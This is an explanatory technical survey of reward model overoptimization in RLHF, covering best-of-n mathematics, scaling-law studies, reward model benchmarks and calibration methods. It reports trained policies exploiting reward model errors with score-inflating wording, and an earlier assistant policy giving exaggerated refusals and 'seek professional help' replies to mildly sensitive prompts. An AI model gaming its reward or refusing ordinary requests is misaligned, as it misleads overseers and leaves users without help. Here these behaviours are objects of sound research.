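Selection is easiest to study in best-of-n sampling, because the language model doesn't change. Let a response's true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward score is $S = X + Z$. A system draws 16 responses and returns the one with the highest score.

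The score has variance $1+1=2$. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages

$$\sqrt{2}\times 1.766 \approx 2.50$$

Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.25, and so is its expected error, although the errors of all 16 responses average 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

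$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

A reward model with a quarter of the error variance would return a response with an expected score of 1.97 and an expected quality of 1.58.

With perfect scores, the selected response would have had a quality of 1.77, so the error in the scores lowers its quality by about half a point. The error also makes the selected response look 1.25 points better than it is. Halving every score would remove this exaggeration but wouldn't recover the lost quality, because the same response would still be selected.

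The gap grows with the number of draws:

| Responses drawn | KL distance | Expected score | Expected quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The KL distances come from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Quality never falls in this model, however many responses the system draws. A widening gap is therefore not enough to show overoptimization, and a developer who stopped as soon as the gap widened would give up real improvement.

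### What makes quality fall

Quality can fall if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a reward model judges every response perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 contains a garbled string that adds 10 points to its score. With 16 draws, a garbled response rarely turns up, and the highest-scoring response has an expected quality of 1.74. This rises to 2.27 with 100 draws, then falls to 1.37 with 1,000 and about 0.9 with 3,000, when the system nearly always finds a garbled response and returns it. With even more draws, quality recovers somewhat because the system can choose the best of several garbled responses. If the error follows a power law, however, more draws keep turning up larger errors, and expected quality sinks back toward the average.

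In best-of-n sampling, the average quality of the chosen responses can't fall below the starting model's average as long as the reward model's error is independent of quality, because a better response is always at least as likely to win as a worse one with the same error. Optimization can make responses worse than the starting model's only if the error is systematic and grows as quality drops.

Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length above the usual, in arbitrary units, and suppose its score is $\ell$ and its true quality is $\ell - \ell^2/4$. (These formulas are invented too.) Between $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$, the score is off by at most a quarter of a point. Quality peaks at 1 when $\ell = 2$ and falls back to 0 at $\ell = 4$.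 At $\ell = 6$, quality is −3 while the score is 6. If the training data contained only answers with $\ell$ below 1, no comparison would have contradicted the rule that longer is better.

Bai and colleagues ran into such an error while training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. At an earlier stage of the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek professional help when they expressed the slightest displeasure. The policy's scores on harmful requests had reached the upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside their range. The team attributed the problem to how it had collected the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained little about what an excellent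 reply to a harmful request looks like. Flat refusals scored well, so training did not push the policy toward better replies. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

### A simulation with a model as the judge

Measuring how quality changes over a whole training run takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They optimized a policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, against each small reward model and tracked the gold reward, scaling it so that the starting policy averaged 0.

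They plotted the gold reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. The square root is a natural choice because, as Bai and colleagues explain, a small change to a policy alters the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL distance in proportion to the square of that size. Early in training, reward therefore rises roughly in a straight line with $d$.

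The gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The $\alpha$ terms describe the initial gain, and the $\beta$ terms describe how quickly further optimization reduces it. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol.) In best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that $d$. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that $d$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward in best-of-n sampling would peak at a KL distance of 4, or about 150 draws, and would return to its starting level after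 more than 20 million draws.

Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula gives the size of the gap, because the team couldn't find a formula that fit the small reward models' own scores well. Those scores kept rising roughly in line with $d$.

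Larger reward models did better. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit all sizes and only $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model let the policy go further before its gains wore off. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, and part of the shortfall in the initial slope to selection on noise. They inferred this from the shape of the curves, without sorting the outputs by kind.

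More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced the gap, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same data four times had no effect on it. Weak evidence suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. If that were reliable, developers could predict overoptimization with a test that takes little compute, as several benchmarks now attempt to do.

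In a comparison of only two policy sizes, size made little difference to the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both.

The simulation's gold reward comes from a model, and no person rated the policies' outputs. This makes the setting easier than real RLHF in at least two ways. The gold reward model always preferred the response it scored higher, whereas human raters are inconsistent and disagree with one another. The gold and small reward models also shared an architecture, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate the same confident but wrong responses, the gold reward rises with the small model's score and the simulation shows no problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their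 design also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective can widen the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL distance a policy had reached. A heavy penalty made a policy stop moving earlier, but at any given distance it raised the score from the small reward model without raising the gold reward.

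In this experiment, the penalty improved quality no more than stopping the run earlier would have. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far the policy can move in each update, which slows its drift from the starting model even with the penalty set to zero.

A fixed KL limit doesn't transfer between methods either. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting quality, such as a new phrasing habit that changes neither human ratings nor the reward model's score. When the team plotted the gold reward against the small reward model's score instead of KL distance, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning had the larger gap at first and later reached a higher peak.

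### Curves from human raters

Stiennon and colleagues had found a curve of this shape with human labelers two years before the simulation. They trained a range of summarizers against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how hard each one optimized the score. Labelers then compared their summaries with the human-written references. Light optimization made labelers like the summaries more. With heavier optimization, their preference fell while the reward model predicted further gains.

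Independent, normally distributed error can't produce such a fall, so this reward model must also have had heavy-tailed or systematic errors. Part of the reason may be that the model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, had trained on only about three quarters as many comparisons as the final version.

The decline in human ratings occurred in policies that had moved far from their starting point. With the early reward model, penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, so halving the penalty let the policy move five times as far. One policy on the curve reached 250. The final summarizers, which people preferred to the reference summaries, stopped at 14 and 18. Developers can therefore train usefully with a reward model that would fail under stronger optimization, provided they use human ratings to decide when to stop.

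A score can also become a worse guide to human ratings without anyone optimizing against it. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the fine-tuned models, but only about 50% after RLHF, which is no better than chance. The policy was trained on the reward model's scores, not on ROUGE. As summaries improve, the remaining differences between them may be ones that word overlap doesn't capture.

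### Predicted and actual Elo scores

Bai and colleagues measured the gap in a chatbot and traced part of it to its sources. They saved checkpoints during training and calculated two Elo scores for each. For the predicted score, they had each checkpoint respond to held-out prompts and converted its average reward score to Elo points. For the actual score, crowdworkers talked to two checkpoints at once and picked the better response at each turn. The predicted scores were far higher than the actual ones.

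The gap could have widened for three reasons. First, the prompts differed. Each held-out prompt was an existing conversation, mostly written by other models, to which the checkpoint added a single response. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the two checkpoints under test had written all the earlier responses, and people decided where to go next. Second, the conversion to Elo may have exaggerated the differences between checkpoints. If the reward model scores checkpoint A 2 points above B, and B 2 points above C, then A leads C by 4 points, which predicts that A will win 98% of comparisons. That prediction may be too high even if each 2-point lead correctly predicts an 88% win rate. Third, the reward model itself may have overrated the later checkpoints' responses relative to human ratings.

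To separate these explanations, the team applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations. The average reward scores there implied much lower Elo scores than those on the held-out prompts, so the change of prompts accounted for a significant part of the gap (the term $s$ in the breakdown above). The team then treated the response the reward model scored higher at each turn as the winner of a vote, and calculated Elo scores from those votes. The result was about the same as with the average scores, so the conversion probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The reward model's choices favored the later checkpoints more than the crowdworkers' choices did.

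A developer who compared only the training curve with the crowdworkers' Elo scores would have blamed the reward model for the whole difference and might have retrained it. Training and scoring on conversations like those users have would address the part caused by prompts. The finding comes from one training run, and such a large effect is less likely in single-turn tasks such as summarization, where the policy's earlier replies don't shape the next prompt.

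Bai and colleagues also used a test that needs no new human judgments. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimized a policy against only one of them. The two reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the one it was trained against scored it higher than the other did. Both scored the policy on the same prompts, so the difference reveals errors that depend on which half of the data a reward model saw. The test misses errors that both reward models learn, such as a preference for confident wording picked up from the crowdworkers, so the true gap may be much larger. Larger reward models were more robust in this test, as they later were in the simulation.

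### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as picking the best from many responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$, its gain over the starting policy can't exceed

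$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles the best-of-16 example. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average when $n$ is large. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so the policy can't do better than choosing the best relevant one among those. A limit on KL distance similarly restricts how selective the policy can be. In the best-of-16 example, with $K = 1.8$, the bound is 1.92, while perfect scores achieve 1.77 and the noisy ones 1.25.

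Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons would justify only about 0.7 more units of KL distance. A policy that moves further gains nothing more from the same data and risks overoptimization. The bound doesn't determine whether quality then falls or levels off, because that depends on the reward model's errors.

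To test the formula, they repeated the earlier simulation with newer models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its preferences had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. When they added random noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, the fit for $\sqrt{\log M}$ dropped to about 95–96%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest reward model.

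Over the whole range, $M$ grew 500-fold but $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by only 40%, so the data support strongly diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The test also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Like the 2022 simulation, the test involved no human raters, and it didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the advice on KL budgets is still untested in the setting where developers need it.

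### Rise and decline in large training runs

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimization in a much larger training run at ByteDance. They expanded their training set from one million prompts to six million, but the final result was no better than with the smaller set. Scores on a separate test set rose until about step 3,500 and then declined.

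The timing of the decline depended on how the system rewarded a task. On tasks that used a Bradley–Terry reward model, or a language model comparing responses with a reference picked by that reward model, test scores peaked at around step 2,100. Where the language model could compare a response with a known correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. Where a program checked the result, for instance by running code, they improved to the end. This pattern is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the reward, because running the code leaves few errors to exploit. But the type of reward varied with the type of task, so some of the difference may come from creative writing having less room for improvement than coding.

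These curves show test scores, which Shen and colleagues do not say are human ratings. Their human evidence comes from reading individual outputs. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's response scored above 0.5, which was supposed to mean that it beat the reference. But the researchers found that many high-scoring responses were worse than the references and relied on patterns of wording that inflated their scores. The problem was more common and severe at higher scores. They give no counts, and the readers presumably knew the scores, so this is weaker evidence than a blind rating study. Still, independent, normally distributed errors would not make the highest-scoring responses the worst ones.

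The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit the reward on them. With these prompts, the policy kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, whereas it had plateaued with the original training set. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results. In a human evaluation of the larger of two policies, this selection, combined with more coding and mathematics early in training, raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6. The evaluation didn't test the two changes separately, so the prompt selection may account for only part of the gain.

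## Which tests of a reward model predict how people will rate the trained policy

The surest way to compare two reward models is to train a policy against each and have people judge the results. Because this is expensive, developers usually test reward models before training, on a fixed set of responses whose ranking they already know. A small gap between scores and human ratings on such a test doesn't guarantee a small gap after training, since training produces responses that the test didn't contain and favors those that the reward model scores too highly. Pairwise accuracy still has some predictive value, though more for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning.

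### A test against 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations against human judgments of the trained policies. The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 language models, along with the choices made by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, science and coding, and 32 responses to each prompt from a single model.

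To find out which test results predict a good policy, the team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored every response. For each reward model, the team paired the top-scoring response to each prompt, labeled "chosen", with a "rejected" response from a randomly drawn rank. They used the same ranks for every reward model. They then trained nine copies of the language model, one on each reward model's pairs, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor chosen over rejected responses without a reinforcement learning loop. Only the reward model differed between the copies.

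Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models. The table gives the resulting Elo-type scores, each with a margin of about 10 points, next to each reward model's accuracy at telling correct from incorrect answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Human score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
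| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| *None (starting model)* | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

The best policy would win about 55% of comparisons with the starting model. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, led to no improvement detectable from the votes.

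Pairwise accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted these scores best. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 as their main result. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

Another measure, how well each reward model ranked the 20 language models overall, had a correlation close to zero with the votes. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while misjudging many individual responses, because the mistakes average out, but training a policy depends on the individual comparisons.

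Scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. But the team had picked popular reward models that already did well on it. The differences among their similarly high scores may be mostly noise, so the negative correlation doesn't show that a low score would be better.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 itself is probably too high because it is the best result from several dozen combinations of metric and category. Removing just one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between the table's two columns from about 0.60 to about 0.33.

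The experiment also left out the hardest part of RLHF, which is continuing to score new responses as the policy moves away from the starting model. Each reward model scored only the starting model's responses, once.

### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

In the best-of-16 example, where quality and error were independent and normally distributed, accuracy would tell a developer everything. If $d$ is the share of the winning score that reflects real quality, then the reward model's accuracy on random pairs is

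$$a = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

The example had $d = 0.5$, which gives an accuracy of 75%. An accuracy of 85% would mean $d \approx 0.79$.

With other kinds of error, accuracy can be a badly misleading measure. The reward model that misjudged only garbled responses, which were one in 1,000, is about 99.9% accurate because a random pair seldom includes one. It selects better responses than the 75% model from 100 draws. From 1,000 draws it selects worse ones, because the draws usually include a garbled response, which it scores highest. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore be a mistake under heavy optimization.

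Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for such differences in trained reward models. They made ten reward models by flipping a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data, then optimized a policy against each. Any of the ten could play the part of the human raters for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy had achieved:

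$$\frac{\text{gold reward gained by optimizing the other reward model}}{\text{gold reward gained by optimizing the gold reward model itself}}$$

If direct optimization raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimization against the substitute raises it by 1, the ratio is 0.5.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different ratios and differ in overoptimization. The gold reward hardly fell, however hard the team optimized, when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every substitute, even at similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can't predict overoptimization. No people rated the policies. The reinforcement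 learning runs also had no KL penalty, so a developer who stops early may see smaller differences.

### Building a better test set

If a test's correct answers differ from its incorrect ones in length or style, a reward model can pass by recognizing that difference. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how much this matters on mathematics problems, where an answer key can replace human raters. They ran best-of-n sampling with 14 existing reward models and calculated a "degree of overoptimization" for each, defined as the area between the reward-model score curve and the true-reward curve, divided by the area under the true-reward curve. They then built 16 versions of a test from the same problems and checked how well each predicted the degree of overoptimization. The table gives the share of variation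 explained ($r^2$) for six of these versions, with one of two policies.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly picked model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4o in three styles | 0.21 |
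| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly picked models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly picked models | Three from randomly picked models | 0.94 |

The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word pieces), while the machine-written versions averaged 407. The GPT-4 solutions also tended to be long.

Kim and colleagues make three recommendations:

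- Keep chosen and rejected responses as similar as possible in everything except correctness.
- Compare several chosen and rejected responses per prompt instead of one pair.
- Take the responses from many different models, since restyled versions of one response add little.

They also caution against treating the degree of overoptimization as the goal. One test design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with that measure but explained only 74% of the variation in policies' results after reinforcement learning, while another explained over 83%. With so few reward models, the difference may be chance. Another reason for caution is that the measure reflects the size of the gap between score and true quality, not whether quality falls. In the best-of-16 example, the score is always twice the true quality, so the degree of overoptimization would be 1 even though quality never declines.

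Wen and colleagues also found that using more responses per prompt helped slightly. Going from two responses to five raised the Spearman correlation from about 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.69 for most measures. When they simulated noisy annotators and held the number of comparisons fixed, the extra responses helped predict best-of-n results but made no significant difference for reinforcement learning.

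The quality of the responses in a pair mattered more than which model had written them. The most informative pairs compared a top response with a middling one for reinforcement learning, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n. This is probably because reinforcement learning moves the policy further, so the reward model compares good responses for more of the run. Expected calibration error, which measures how closely score differences match preference rates, hardly predicted the policy's results in either setting. Stretching or shrinking all the scores would change the calibration error without changing which response best-of-n sampling selects.

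A reward model should also give a response about the same score when its wording changes but its quality doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on transformed inputs and trained some to be more robust to them. Outputs obtained with the more robust models won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs obtained with a standard one.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

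*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a test's value depends on the way a developer uses the scores. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

For best-of-n sampling, the team had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks and used 113 reward models to select among them. The average quality of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2*. That correlation is high, but best-of-n sampling is the easier case because the reward model scores only responses from an unchanged language model, much as it does in the test.

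Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine automatic benchmarks. Reward models with very low scores on *RewardBench 2* produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies with about the same average, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. *RewardBench 2* could therefore identify bad reward models but not rank the decent ones.

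The team reported each policy's best checkpoint over a range of settings, which may have hidden real differences between reward models. Suppose policies trained with two reward models both reach a score of 60, but one then falls to 50 while the other stays at 60. Both would be reported as 60. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer without frequent human ratings, who could easily miss the peak. The automatic benchmarks may also fail to measure qualities that people would notice.

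Some reward models with top scores on *RewardBench 2* produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy, or had trained on preference data with different prompts. Some of them descended from Llama 3.1 8B, as the policy did, but had gone through different post-training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

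This effect did not appear in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose reward models and policies all started from the same model. The nine policies trained with DPO don't show an obvious pattern either. InternLM2-7B did well despite coming from a different model family than the policy, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not help. Matching the reward model to the policy may matter mainly when the reward model has to keep scoring a policy as it changes over a long training run, but none of these studies compared the two training methods directly.

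### Do less accurate reward models train better policies?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small language models to give long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training to get versions with different accuracies. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a moderately accurate version.

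The evidence for this is weak because other reward models, not people, judged the policies. The judges were 69.6% accurate for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, hardly better than the most accurate reward models under test, which reached about 69%, 77% and 70%. Averaging over many answers removes a judge's random errors, but not a consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer.

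Chance can also decide which reward model appears to train the best policy. If ten reward models trained equally good policies and only chance separated their results, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. We should therefore expect a moderately accurate one to win even if accuracy makes no difference. Evidence for the paradox would have to show the most accurate reward models repeatedly doing worse in new training runs with human raters.

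There is nevertheless a sound reason why a more accurate reward model could train a worse policy in a limited time. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point to reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but how much policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of each response also depends on the differences between those scores.

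Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true qualities of 1, 2 and 3. Reward model A scores them 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, which wrongly ranks the second answer above the third. In the simplest version of policy gradient, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, average quality at first rises 30 times as fast with B. If training continues without a KL penalty, training with B makes the policy settle on the second answer, with a quality of 2, while training with A eventually makes it settle on the third, with a quality of 3. The better choice of reward model therefore depends on how long the developer trains.

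Multiplying all of A's scores by 30 would remove its disadvantage here, and developers often rescale scores to a common range. But rescaling doesn't help if A's scores already span the full range on answers the policy almost never writes, while its scores for likely answers fall in a narrow band.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long. They also prove, for the simplified kind of policy in the illustration, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a substitute reward model that had higher variance sometimes produced a better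 policy than training with the true reward.

The evidence only partly supports reward variance as an explanation for the accuracy paradox. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, for relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best small policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward model, but for factuality its scores were less variable. This variability was measured over the course of training, so it is not quite the same as the variance among scores for different responses to one prompt at the start.

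Variance also depends on the policy, and Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works well for one policy can cause another to make very slow progress. This may partly explain why reward models from a different lineage did badly in reinforcement learning. A developer can check the variance without human ratings by sampling several responses per prompt from the starting policy and measuring how much their scores vary. Very low variance suggests that training will be slow. High variance doesn't show that the reward model is good, because over-scored responses also raise it.

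## Turning score differences into probabilities of human preference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 1.2 points higher than another should win 77% of human comparisons. A reward model is calibrated for pairs if its predicted percentages match how often people prefer the higher-scored response. For example, among all pairs where it predicts an 80% preference, people should prefer the higher-scored response in 80%. Developers need calibration to predict a win rate from scores, or to identify comparisons uncertain enough to send to human raters.

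The definition applies to groups of pairs. An 80% rate could mean that four in five raters prefer the higher-scored response in every pair, or that raters all agree on each pair and the reward model is wrong about one pair in five. With one human label per pair, the two cases look identical.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram compares predicted with observed preference rates:

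1. Collect human comparisons of responses to the same prompt, leaving out any on which the reward model trained.
2. Put the higher-scored response first and convert the score difference into a probability with the logistic function.
3. Sort the pairs into bins by that probability, such as 50–60% and 60–70%.
4. For each bin, calculate the average prediction and the share of pairs in which people preferred the first response.
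5. Plot the shares against the average predictions. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

The order in step 2 must not depend on what people chose. If the preferred response always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every bin.

The table shows 1,000 invented pairs from an overconfident reward model.

| Bin | Pairs | Average prediction | People preferred the higher-scored response | Difference |
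|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 58% | 7 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 82% | 13 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\big|$$

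The weighted average here is 0.3 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.15 × 14 + 0.1 × 13, or about 8 percentage points.

Chance alone produces some calibration error. With 100 pairs in the top bin, the observed share has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would seldom have a measured error of exactly zero.

ECE can also be low for useless predictions. In the illustration, people prefer the higher-scored response in 62% of all pairs, so predicting 62% for every pair would bring the ECE close to zero while ignoring how much the scores differ. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but compares methods by log loss and Brier score. Log loss is the loss used to train reward models, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Both improve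 when predictions are better calibrated and when they better separate easy pairs from hard ones.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic methods

Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one positive number $T$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)}{T}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls predictions toward 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. The developer leaves the reward model unchanged and picks the $T$ that minimizes log loss on held-out human comparisons. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fitted $T$ on 11,026 pairs and evaluated the result on 11,535 others with different prompts.

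As an illustration, let two responses score 2.2 and 1.0. The difference of 1.2 implies a 77% preference, but people prefer the first response in only 65% of such pairs. We need $\sigma(1.2/T)=0.65$, so

$$T = \frac{1.2}{\log(0.65/0.35)} = \frac{1.2}{0.619} \approx 1.94$$

On these pairs, the correction lowers the log loss from 0.683 to 0.647. Giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred would result in a log loss of 0.693, so overconfidence had eliminated most of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The same temperature would also correct the predictions in the table's other bins, because their observed rates follow the same curve.

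A single temperature may not correct the errors at every score difference. With $T=1.94$, the predicted probability that people prefer a response with a 3-point lead falls from 95% to 82%. If people actually prefer the leading response in 90% of those pairs, the right temperature for them is 1.37, even if 1.94 fits other pairs.

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(a\,d + b)$$

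where $d$ is the score difference. With $b=0$ this is temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. Swapping the two responses should turn a probability of 65% into 35%, which forces $b$ to be 0 unless the order carries information, such as raters' tendency to favor whichever response they see first. Platt scaling therefore adds little for pairs. It is more useful for single responses, where the intercept can correct predictions that are too high across the board.

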